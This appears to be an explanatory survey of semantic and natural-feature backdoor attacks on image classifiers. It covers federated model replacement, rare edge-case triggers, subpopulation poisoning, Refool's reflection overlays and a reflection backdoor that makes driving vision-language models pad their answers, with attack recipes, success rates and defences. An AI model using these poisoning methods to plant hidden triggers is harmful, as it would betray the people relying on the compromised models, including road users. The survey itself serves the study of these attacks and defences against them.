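# Semantic and natural-feature triggers for image classifier backdoors

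## What counts as a natural-feature backdoor

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "stop sign". It learns from training images that people have labelled. A backdoor is behaviour, picked up during that training, that makes the network give an answer an attacker has chosen when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The backdoor stays hidden in normal use because the network performs about as well as any other on ordinary pictures.

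A natural-feature backdoor, also called a semantic backdoor, responds to ordinary visual content, such as a car's colour, a reflection in a window or a pair of sunglasses. Much of the early research instead used triggers that would not appear in a photograph by chance, such as a patch of coloured pixels in one corner. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (January 2026) described work on semantic backdoors as scarcer than work on other backdoors.

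### The stamped square

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the simplest attack with a small red square. The attacker stamps the square on a small fraction of the training images, typically about 1%, and changes their labels to "dog", whatever the images show. Besides the new label, the square is the only thing these images reliably share, so the network learns to treat it as evidence for "dog". The trained network labels a photograph of a horse correctly, but labels the same photograph "dog" if the attacker adds the square.

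The square is the trigger, "dog" is the target class, and the 1% is the poison rate. If the attacker wants only triggered horse images to be misclassified, "horse" is the source class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, because a user who sees poor clean accuracy will discard the model.

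Some typical values come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared test suite for attacks and defences, reports 93.65% clean accuracy for a common network trained on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With a patch stamped on 5% of the training set, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports 92.35% clean accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.52% for the same architecture. With 10% stamped, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports 91.32% clean accuracy and an ASR of 95.03%. In these results, the attack lowers clean accuracy by about one to two points and succeeds on roughly nine in ten triggered images.

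Both definitions depend on the choice of denominator. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages ASR over the whole test set. One in ten CIFAR-10 test images is already a dog, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10% by that measure. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, exclude the target class. They also calculate the poison rate as a share of the images outside the target class (the source pool), while the survey uses the full dataset. The two rates are close, since 1% of CIFAR-10's source pool is 450 images, or 0.9% of the dataset. The denominator matters much more when an attacker poisons only the target class, because altering 10% of the dog pictures alters only 1% of the dataset.

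### Triggers that a camera can record

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, distinguish pixel-pattern backdoors, which need someone to edit the digital image, from semantic backdoors, which produce the attacker's output on unmodified images. Their example, which they later tested with car photographs, is a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. A semantic trigger is therefore meaningful content that can occur in an unedited photograph, whether an object, a colour, a texture or a scene effect such as a shadow.

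Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, use sets to distinguish semantic triggers from pixel patterns. X is the set of inputs the model receives in ordinary use, and X\* is the set of inputs that contain the trigger. A pixel pattern, such as a stamped square, doesn't appear in ordinary photographs, so the two sets don't overlap. With a semantic trigger, X\* lies inside X, so the model has two tasks that require different labels for the same pictures, and it cannot be accurate at both. The attacker therefore needs X\* to be a small part of X. Blue sky would not work as a trigger, because it is so common that the classifier's frequent errors would be obvious.

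This overlap also affects the measurement of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy and ASR are measured on separate images when the trigger is a stamped square, but with a semantic trigger, some images in the clean test set already contain it. Clean accuracy falls each time the backdoor fires on one of them. If 1% of the test photographs contain the feature, a backdoor that always fires can lower clean accuracy by up to one percentage point. Xu and colleagues describe this effect for attacks that relabel existing photographs, and note that the loss depends on the rule the model learns and need not equal the poison rate.

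The boundary between the two types is less clear than the set notation suggests, because an attacker can add a trigger to a physical object, which then appears in an unedited photograph. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the stamped-patch attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) digitally pasted a yellow square onto training pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting model misclassified 90.3% of stop signs that carried the square, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

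Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov class such a note as a physical trigger, which the attacker must place in the scene. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* treats a physical backdoor as arguably a special case of the semantic one, with a nearby object as the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues list eyeglass frames under both patch triggers and semantic triggers. Sorting triggers by appearance evidently leaves much unclear, so it is more informative to sort them by what the attacker has to do and when.

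### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normal model misclassifies them. An adversarial example only requires the attacker to alter the image at inference, when the trained model is in use. A pixel-pattern backdoor also requires the attacker to corrupt the training, so it takes more access to achieve the same misclassification.

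*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched an ordinarily trained network for patches that behave like a planted trigger. It found one that changed about 22 × 22 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The planted patch used for comparison covered about 48 × 48 pixels, nearly five times the area. In that case, poisoning the training would not have given the attacker a smaller patch.

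"Strictly" is too strong, though, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain why in their later paper. Finding an adversarial perturbation requires analysing or querying the model, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger in advance. The trigger can also be tiny. They planted a single-pixel trigger in a classifier for ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Gu and colleagues had made a related point about road signs, where an attacker who can choose the sticker can choose an inconspicuous one. The argument holds for the access an attacker needs, but it does not show that an adversarial attack always takes less effort or is harder to notice.

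Unlike a backdoor triggered by a stamped square, a semantic backdoor can make a model misclassify images that the attacker never modifies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain roadside advertisement as a stop sign but has no access to the images from the cars' cameras. To use adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of physical billboards. A backdoor planted in training would make every car with that model misread the advertisement wherever it appears, without further action.

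Standard descriptions of the field do not yet fully account for this. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This holds for the stamped square but not for the advertisement.

An attacker who uses a natural feature as the trigger gives up some control over when the backdoor fires. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) discusses an earlier attack by Chen and colleagues whose trigger is a combination of objects in one photograph, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. It objects that this is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker has to wait for a suitable scene and cannot activate the backdoor at will. How much control the attacker loses depends on the feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the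 attacker may choose a feature that occurs by itself, such as a car colour, or one that only the attacker owns, such as a special hat. More common features are more likely to cause accidental activation, in which the backdoor fires on an image that nobody meant to use as an attack.

### Four combinations

An attacker may alter images during training, at inference, at both or at neither. In the table, "altered" means the digital image was changed, so a Post-it note on a real sign does not count.

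| | Image unaltered at inference | Image altered at inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Training images unaltered** | An annotator falsifies the labels of street photographs that show a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light; any later photograph with all three can activate the backdoor | An annotator falsifies the labels of photographs that share some visual feature; at inference a generator redraws the attacker's image so that it has the feature |
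| **Training images altered** | Malicious code adds a trigger object to training images; later an ordinary photograph of that object activates the backdoor | The attacker pastes a yellow square onto stop signs in the training set and again onto the test image |

The bottom-right cell is the digital version of the experiment by Gu and colleagues, and the top-left cell is the attack by Chen and colleagues. The top-right cell is the attack by Xu and colleagues, who leave every training image unchanged but repaint each test image with a neural network. The bottom-left cell is a possibility that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe, in which the training set has too few examples of a natural feature, so the attacker manufactures more but still needs no access to the images at inference.

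The word "natural" can describe either stage, and papers do not always specify which. Attacks in the top row are natural in their training images, those in the left column are natural in their activation, and only those in the top-left cell are both. Some papers use the word for appearance alone. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) describes natural triggers as semantic features already present in images, such as racing stripes on cars, but its own attack synthesises the poisoned pictures by writing the trigger into the internal code of an image generator. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* uses "natural backdoor" for a weakness that arises in ordinary training with no attacker involved. Researchers disagree about whether such a weakness, or a rare but innocent feature, should be called a backdoor.

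### Who can plant one

Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker is an outsourced trainer. A customer specifies the network, sends it away for training, and checks the returned model on private test images. The trainer can add poisoned examples, change the training settings or set the network's weights by hand. The only constraints are that the model must keep the customer's architecture and reach the accuracy the customer expects. Someone who publishes a ready-made model for others to adapt has much the same power.

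A data contributor slips images, usually with labels attached, into a dataset that someone else will train on, but has no control over the training itself. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which only about 100 poisoned examples were enough against datasets collected from the web.

An annotator has even less control, since they can change only the labels, and is therefore confined to the top row of the table. Companies often gather their own photographs and pay another firm to label them. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, people widely regard this arrangement as safe because the images come from a trusted source. The paper's weather example suggests that false labels can be enough for an attack. If every training picture taken on a cloudy day carries the attacker's label, the model may learn to associate clouds with that label.

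In federated learning, many devices each train a copy of a shared model on their own private data and send updates to a central server, which averages them. A malicious participant controls its data, its training procedure and the exact update it submits, but not the averaging or anyone else's training. Controlling the update is far more effective than controlling only the data. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400.

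Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe another kind of attacker, who corrupts the code that computes the training error without seeing the data or the finished model.

### Labels, and three defences

Attacks also differ in whether the labels are correct. In dirty-label poisoning the labels are wrong, as when a horse with a red square is labeled "dog", and a person who looks through the data can spot the error. In clean-label poisoning every label matches its image. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of dogs, and the model still learns to associate the trigger with dogs. This is harder to spot, but NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. In a clean-image attack, the attacker changes labels and leaves every training image untouched.

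Defenders have three main approaches. Dataset filtering removes suspected poisoned examples from the training set, often by searching for outliers in the network's internal representation of the images. Trigger inversion, the method used in *Neural Cleanse* by Wang and colleagues (2019), searches for the smallest change that pushes most images into each class, and treats an unusually small one as a sign of a backdoor. Input purification alters or cleans each image before classification to destroy any trigger. Most of the defences in *BackdoorBench* easily remove the plain stamped patch, but NIST warns that semantic triggers are difficult for methods that reconstruct a trigger, because those methods are generally designed to find a fixed pattern.

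## Green cars and striped walls as triggers

In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced semantic backdoors for images with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They wanted a classifier to label certain cars as birds and classify everything else correctly. They tried three triggers: green paint (in 30 of the dataset's car pictures), racing stripes (in 21), and a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (in 12). They chose these features because the dataset already contained examples, so they did not have to add a trigger to any image. The attacker added faint random noise to its training copies to help the model generalise, but the noise was not part of the trigger.

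### Replacing the shared model

The researchers simulated federated learning with 100 participants and divided the training images unevenly among them. In each round, the server sent the current model to 10 randomly chosen participants. Each trained it on their own images and returned an update, and the server averaged the updates. Only the attacker had images containing the trigger.

Poisoning the attacker's own data achieves little here, because each update has a weight of only 1/100 in the new shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got around this with a method they call model replacement. Let G be the current shared model and B the backdoored model that the attacker has trained, each written as a long list of numbers. Instead of B, the attacker submits

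G + 100 × (B − G).

The server takes the difference between this submission and G, multiplies it by 1/100 and adds it to G, which gives B. The server also adds the other nine updates, but late in training they are small and mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to B.

To produce B, the attacker starts from G and trains on batches of 64 images. In each batch, 20 are trigger images labelled "bird" and the rest are ordinary images with correct labels. The network learns from this mixture to tell a green car from other cars. The attacker also trains in smaller steps than the honest participants, which keeps B close to G and helps the backdoor last.

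In the main test, the attacker took part in a single round. Backdoor accuracy, the paper's term for ASR, rose immediately to almost 100%, then gradually declined over the next 95 rounds. Accuracy on ordinary images did not drop. Data poisoning without the scaling step could not plant the backdoor in one round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning by 20%.

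The decline was uneven, with backdoor accuracy dipping soon after the attack and then rising again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small steps, because most models very close to the attacker's model B lack the backdoor. They suggest that the first honest updates move the shared model out of the backdoored region and that later rounds tend to bring it back.

### A test built on three photographs

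For each trigger, the researchers kept three photographs out of the attacker's training data, which left 27 green cars, 18 cars with racing stripes and 9 cars in front of striped walls. They randomly rotated and cropped these three photographs to make 1,000 test images.

This test shows that the backdoor works on photographs the attacker did not train on and tolerates changes in framing, but it reveals much less about green cars in general. All the versions of one photograph share the same car, paint, light and background, so the effective sample is closer to three than to 1,000. If the backdoor worked on only 37% of green cars, the model would still label all three cars as birds about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The three photographs also come from the same dataset as the training images, so the test does not show whether the backdoor works on green cars photographed under other conditions.

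*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) criticises the experiment for targeting a specific set of images without testing on held-out green cars. The criticism overlooks the three held-out photographs, but its main point is fair.

The test also does not count cars without the trigger that the model labels as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that false positives are not well defined for this kind of backdoor, because the model correctly labels many images "bird". One could still count the blue and red cars that the model labels as birds. Overall accuracy is too coarse to reveal these errors. Cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10's images, so if the backdoor also fired on one ordinary car in fifty, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

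Some later work makes the effect even harder to see. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) reuses the striped-wall trigger but removes the trigger images from both the honest participants' data and the ordinary test set. Clean accuracy therefore cannot fall when an innocent picture of a car by a striped wall triggers the backdoor.

### Why the striped wall outlasted the green car

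The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car backdoor, even though the attacker had a third as many pictures to train on. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest updates are more likely to overwrite what the model learned about green cars, because green cars are closer to the honest participants' data. No honest participant had pictures of green cars, but many had pictures of other cars, which look similar.

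Their word-prediction experiments follow the same pattern. The trigger is the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the attacker wants the model to suggest "delicious" next. The word "is" occurs 8.6 million times in the training corpus, while "tastes" occurs about 11,000 times. Replacing "is" with "tastes" in the trigger halved the size of the update the attacker needed, from 53.3 to 26.7.

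In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested what makes the image backdoor fade. They planted the striped-wall backdoor again, using seven photographs, and then changed which images the honest participants had in their data. The backdoor lasted much longer when other car pictures were removed and faded sooner when bird pictures were removed. Removing other kinds of image made little difference. Their explanation is that the network represents poisoned and ordinary cars in similar ways, but the two carry different labels, so each honest update on ordinary cars works against the backdoor. Bird pictures carry the attacker's target label and help preserve the association.

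This is good evidence that ordinary cars erase the backdoor. But Dai and Li did not compare walls with paint, so the idea that resemblance explains the whole gap between the two triggers is still a guess. Each trigger had only three test photographs, so some of the gap could be chance.

Honest participants in real systems might also have correctly labelled pictures containing the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected the attack to still succeed then, but to fade faster. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this case with digits handwritten by 3,383 people. The attacker tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s, so the trigger was a person's handwriting. Honest participants could have the same 7s with the right label. The attack weakened when the attacker controlled less than 1% of participants. It also weakened as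 the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50, because a broader trigger is harder to learn without damaging the main task.

Sun and colleagues also found a simple defence against model replacement. The attacker multiplies its update by a large factor, which makes it unusually large, so the server can shrink every update above a fixed size. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

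### Airliners labelled as trucks

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) responded by choosing much rarer triggers. They define an edge-case input as one whose probability under the data distribution is at most some small number p. They exclude zero-probability inputs because a defender can more easily recognise images that never occur in the task.

Their argument for rarity comes from a short calculation about one layer of the network. Let x be the layer's representation of a trigger image and x′ its representation of an ordinary image. The attacker changes the layer's weights by Δ. To leave ordinary images alone, the change must satisfy Δx′ = 0. To change the answer on the trigger image, it must satisfy Δx = d, where d is the required shift in the layer's output. Subtracting gives Δ(x − x′) = d, and therefore

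size of Δ ≥ size of d / distance between x and x′.

The further the trigger image is from ordinary images, the less the weights have to change, and a small change can stay under a limit on the size of updates. The calculation assumes that the layer's output on ordinary images stays exactly the same, which real training does not require, so it supports the strategy but does not guarantee that it works.

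Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels and labelled them "truck". CIFAR-10 has no pictures of this airline's planes. They used 196 photographs for training and 49 for testing, and rotated each by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to get 784 training and 196 test images. The simulation had 200 participants, with 10 taking part in each round. When Wang and colleagues tested defences, the attacker joined one round in ten.

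Plain data poisoning, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found ineffective in federated learning, now worked. It still worked, though more slowly, when the server limited the size of updates, but it failed against Krum, a defence that keeps only the update closest to the others. An attacker who also controlled the training procedure and kept the poisoned model within a set distance of the shared one got past every defence tested.

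The attack depended on rarity, as predicted. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants half of the Southwest pictures, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong. It weakened further when honest participants had 90%.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that a normal model would classify such inputs correctly. They gave one honest participant 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. When Krum excluded both this participant and the attacker, the shared model was poor at recognising WOW planes as planes. Shrunken airline photographs from the web may therefore be difficult for a CIFAR-10 model even without an attack. Measuring the backdoor's effect would require knowing how often a clean model already mistakes a Southwest plane for a truck.

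The WOW participant also shows a drawback of defending against rare triggers. A server that rejects unusual updates also rejects updates from honest people with unusual data, and the model then handles their pictures badly. In a related test, ten honest participants held correctly labelled Southwest pictures, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them.

More recent defences can stop the original trigger. *MARS* (2025) reports that its defence cuts the striped-wall backdoor's success rate from 80% under plain averaging to zero, while clean accuracy stays at about 86%. However, the defence requires the server to examine each participant's update, which many federated systems are designed to prevent because an update can leak the participant's private data.

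### Choosing a subpopulation

Green cars and Southwest planes are both small groups within a larger class. Jagielski and colleagues developed a general method for attacking such groups, which they call subpopulation poisoning. The attacker adds mislabelled examples from one group to the training set, and the model then misclassifies other members of that group, with no change to the test images. This attacker is weaker than a malicious federated participant because it can only add data and cannot see the victim's training set or the finished model's weights. It does have a separate collection of similar images.

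The attacker can choose the group in two ways. With FeatureMatch, the attacker uses annotations such as a car's colour and picks every example with a certain value. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on its own images, records how the network represents each image internally, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to divide the images into, say, 100 groups. On CIFAR-10, groups found from a small network's last layer were easier to attack than groups found from raw pixels. Across the five worst-affected groups, the error rate rose by an average of 32.7 percentage points with the last layer and 18.7 with pixels.

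A cluster doesn't have to match a category that people would name. In a face dataset, one cluster contained mostly, but not only, older white men. An attacker can calculate whether a picture belongs to such a cluster, but may struggle to arrange a scene whose photo would fall in it.

Jagielski and colleagues measure two kinds of damage, both on test images that the attacker has not seen:

- **Target damage** is the poisoned model's error rate minus the clean model's error rate, on images inside the chosen group.
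- **Collateral damage** is the same difference on all other images.

The green-car experiment lacks a measure of collateral damage. Target damage differs slightly from attack success rate because it counts any wrong answer, not only the attacker's chosen label.

Target damage in one CIFAR-10 group reached 74 percentage points with a large network and 126 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the 25,000 training images. When the attacker added as many poisoned examples as the group had members, target damage averaged 61.6 points across the five worst-affected groups, and collateral damage averaged 1.3 points.

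The small collateral percentage can still mean more errors outside the group than inside it, because it applies to far more images. These groups make up roughly 0.7% of the data, or about 70 of the 10,000 test images, so the attack adds about 45 errors inside the group and about 130 outside it. Some of the errors outside may only reflect variation between training runs, since collateral damage was slightly negative in one of the paper's text experiments.

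Dataset filtering worked poorly. On the face dataset, one method found every poisoned example but discarded 25.7% of the training set, and target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

### The price of a rare trigger

A rare trigger disturbs clean accuracy less, lasts longer in a model that keeps training, and needs fewer poisoned examples. Jagielski and colleagues prove the last point for an idealised classifier that gives each group the most common label among its training examples. The attacker can change that label by adding about as many wrongly labelled examples as the group already has. In a training set of 1,000 where the smallest group has a 1% share, 20 added examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

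In their experiments on real networks, however, no group fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many poisoned examples as members. Factors other than size also affect how easily a group can be poisoned. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in a census-income dataset remain much harder to poison than others under stronger attacks.

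The first drawback of rare triggers is a shortage of examples. For cars by striped walls, there were only nine photographs to train on and three to test on. Jagielski and colleagues had the same problem when they varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400. With 400, some clusters had no members in the test set, but using too few makes each cluster so large that the loss of overall accuracy may be noticeable. An attacker can look for more examples elsewhere, as Wang and colleagues did on the web, or create them, as *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) does by using an image-editing model to put sunglasses on people in existing photographs.

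Attackers can also make a backdoor last longer without choosing a rarer trigger. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) roughly doubled the lifespan of existing backdoors by having the attacker change only the weights that honest updates barely change. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a backdoor lasted longer when the poisoning was occasional rather than continuous, taking 250 rounds instead of 53 to settle below 25% accuracy.

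The other drawback is that a rare trigger offers fewer chances to use the backdoor. Cars in front of striped walls, for example, are less common than green cars. None of these experiments measured how often harmless images would set off either backdoor.

This drawback depends on how rare the feature is in use, whereas clean accuracy and durability depend largely on how rare it is in the test and training data. The two can differ greatly, as with Southwest planes, which are absent from CIFAR-10 but common at American airports. The special hat that Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention would be absent from everyone else's pictures, but its owner could wear it any day. An attacker does best with a feature that the dataset lacks and that is easy to produce on demand. An attacker who wants to harm a small group, such as people who wear a particular traditional dress, loses little by choosing a trigger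 that few others will activate.

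## Window reflections, shadows and weather as triggers

An attacker can use software to add reflections, rain or evening light to almost any photograph. This makes them easier to use as triggers than a green car or a striped wall, which the attacker must find in enough existing photographs. However, a network trained on simulated effects may not respond to real ones.

### How Refool imitates a window

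Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, based an attack called Refool on photographs taken through glass. Someone who photographs a shop display from the street often records a faint image of the street as well. Refool imitates this by adding one picture to another:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

Here x is the clean photograph, x_R is a second photograph that serves as the reflection, and x_adv is the poisoned result. The kernel k is a small grid of weights, and the operation ⊗ (convolution) replaces each pixel of x_R with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Refool uses three kernels, which correspond to three ways a reflection can look:

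- If the reflected objects and the objects behind the glass are in the same focal plane, both look sharp. The kernel is then a single number α, between 0.05 and 0.4, which only dims the reflection.
- If the camera focuses on the objects behind the glass, the reflection looks blurry. The kernel is then a Gaussian blur whose width σ lies between 1 and 5.
- Thick glass produces a double image, because light bounces off more than one surface. The kernel then has two non-zero weights, with a strength α between 0.15 and 0.35 and a shift δ of 3 to 8 pixels between the copies.

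Refool picks these values at random for each image, so two poisoned pictures rarely contain the same overlay.

### Choosing 200 reflections

Some pictures make poor triggers. A very small reflection may leave too little for the network to learn, and a very bright one is easy for a person to notice. Liu, Ma and colleagues took 5,000 random photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of everyday scenes, and narrowed them down to 200 by trial and error. Every candidate starts with the same score, and each round has four steps:

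1. Select the 200 candidates with the highest scores (in the first round, a random 200).
2. Add each one to a single training image.
3. Train a temporary network on the result.
4. Add the 200 reflections to validation images from outside the target class, and count how often the network assigns those images to the target class. Each reflection's count is its new score.

Candidates left out of a round receive the median score, so they can still be selected in the next. The validation set had 100 images from each non-target class. Nine rounds were enough to find effective reflections. The researchers ran the search only on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, and then reused the same 200 pictures against other road signs, faces and everyday objects.

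The attacker plants the backdoor by adding a random reflection from this pool to 20% of the target class's training images without changing their labels, which makes this clean-label poisoning. At inference, the attacker blends a reflection from the pool into any image to activate the backdoor.

### Attack results

The table gives the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, and clean accuracy with and without the attack. The accuracy figures for unpoisoned networks come from an appendix to the paper. The last column shows the better result from two rival clean-label attacks. CL adds adversarial noise and small squares, and SIG adds faint stripes.

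| Dataset | Poison rate | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with Refool | Refool ASR | Best clean-label rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 3.16% | 87.40% | 86.30% | 91.67% | 78.03% (CL) |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 2.31% | 99.89% | 99.51% | 85.70% | 51.89% (SIG) |
| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 0.91% | 97.11% | 95.01% | 91.70% | 63.63% (CL) |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.57% | 91.31% | 91.12% | 81.30% | 78.67% (CL) |
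| ImageNet, 12 classes | 3.27% | 91.78% | 90.32% | 82.11% | 63.84% (SIG) |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, second architecture | 3.27% | 93.01% | 92.63% | 75.16% | 68.00% (SIG) |

Refool outperformed both competing attacks on all five datasets, though only narrowly on faces, and Neural Cleanse did not detect its backdoor on any of them. The stamped square from *BadNets* succeeded only 11% to 43% of the time, compared with roughly 90% when the attacker also falsifies labels. The poisoned images in this comparison came from the target class, so the square probably had to work with correct labels, which it was not designed for.

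Clean accuracy fell by about two points at most in these tests, but attacks on other target classes can reduce it more. The appendix reports GTSRB results for four other targets, with ASRs between 88% and 92%. For two of them, clean accuracy fell to between 81% and 82%, about six points below that of the unpoisoned network.

The type of reflection made little difference. On GTSRB, sharp reflections alone gave an ASR of 87.30%, blurred ones 90.46% and double images 90.33%, while a random mixture gave 91.67%. The mixture also had the highest clean accuracy. These gaps are small enough that another training run might change the order. Poisoning more of the target class raised the ASR, which levelled off once about 40% of the class's images had reflections.

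### How natural the reflections were

Refool's reflections look natural, but Liu, Ma and colleagues added all of them digitally. They used the same blending formula and the same pool of 200 pictures in training and at inference.

The training and test reflections came from the same pool of 200, but the network probably saw no more than 18 of them during training. CTSRD has 2,028 training images, of which 0.91%, or about 18, were poisoned with one reflection each. (The number could be higher if the 2,028 leaves out cropped and rotated copies.) The test drew on all 200 reflections and the attack still succeeded 91.70% of the time, so the network must have learned something that most of the pool has in common rather than merely memorising the overlays it saw.

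The researchers built the pool by searching for pictures that work well as triggers, so it is not a fair sample of reflections. Their tests cover only reflections from this pool, although they write that the model gives the target answer for any input that contains a reflection. Besides adding reflected light, a real window dims the scene behind it, and the reflection can be strong in one part of the pane and absent in another.

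Reflections also cause networks with no backdoor to misclassify images. The appendix shows a photograph, containing a real reflection, in which an ordinary classifier labelled a black bear as a rocking chair with 82% confidence. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested nine unpoisoned classifiers on images with Refool's reflections added. Accuracy fell from about 92% to 41–51% on CIFAR-10, from about 97% to 43–47% on GTSRB, and from 91% to 67% on ImageNet.

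Ordinary errors would be scattered over many classes, so they cannot explain an ASR of 90%. But the errors suggest that the overlay hides much of the evidence for the correct label before the backdoor has any effect. As with the Southwest planes, the test lacks a baseline, because Liu, Ma and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned network assigns reflected images to the target class.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger and colleagues pointed out that Refool's reflections were artificial and called for more research on whether the attack works in real settings. A 2025 reflection attack on driving models did not settle the question, because its reflections were digital too.

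### Reflections that slow a driving model

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on vision-language models, which take pictures and a question as input and answer in text. The models answered questions about road scenes in DriveLM, a dataset with six camera views of each scene. The attack aimed to delay the answer without changing its content, on the theory that a self-driving car might then brake too late.

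The attackers chose reflections of people, bicycles, cars, motorbikes, buses and birds. In 10% of the training examples, they added a faint reflection (10% to 30% strength) to the front-camera picture and put a long, irrelevant passage before the correct answer. The passage was either a promise of a funny story or a notice that the model needed an update. ASR here is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produced the passage.

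The backdoor was much less reliable than Refool's. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the ASR with the funny story was below 6% for five of the six objects. With the update notice, it ranged from 12.28% for motorbikes to 45.79% for cars. ASRs for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter varied less, from 13.37% to 42.91% across both passages.

With bicycle reflections, LLaMA-Adapter's attack success rate rose from 2.87% when the attackers poisoned 5% of the training images to 70.92% when they poisoned 20%. The reported figures for the two passages are identical at 5%, 15% and 20%, but not at 10%, so they may not come from separate experiments. The overall rise is probably real, since car reflections followed a similar pattern, but these figures cannot show which passage works better.

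Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the delay by the number of words in the model's answers. In one test with motorbike reflections, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew about 30%, from 176.7 words to 228.8. How long this would delay a car depends on the hardware and on whether the car waits for the full answer before acting.

They also tested reflections that were not in the training data. A model trained on bicycle reflections responded strongly to motorbike reflections, and vice versa. Less similar objects also activated the backdoor, but much less often. Reflections also worked fairly well in a different camera view. One model trained on front-camera reflections had an ASR of 43.11% for that camera and 37.26% for the rear one.

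These results suggest that more varied training examples produce a broader trigger. Refool used a varied pool of reflections, and its backdoor seems to respond to many different overlays, while training on one kind of object gave a narrower trigger. The two attacks differ in too many other ways to be sure that variety explains the difference. If it does, training on varied reflections would help a backdoor work with real windows, but ordinary reflections would also set it off more often.

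### Sunsets, rain and snow

Lighting and weather change the whole picture, which makes them harder to imitate than a faint overlay. Cheng and colleagues used CycleGAN, which trains neural networks to turn one kind of picture into another without matched pairs of examples. They trained it on 250 sunset photographs from a public weather dataset and a tenth of the images in each class of the dataset they planned to attack. It learned to make pictures look as if they were taken at sunset.

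In this attack, the attacker controls the training and releases the model. They add repainted images labelled as the target class to the training set, and later repaint any image they want the model to misclassify. Across nine classifiers, each tested on 200 images, the attack success rate ranged from 85.2% on one face classifier to 99.9% on one traffic-sign classifier. Clean accuracy rose slightly for five classifiers and fell by up to 2.5 percentage points for the other four.

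Cheng and colleagues then found that a network could learn just the purplish tint shared by all the repainted images, rather than the sunset style. A plain purple colour filter was enough to activate the backdoor. Because the tint already separated the poisoned images from the rest, training did not require the network to learn anything more complicated.

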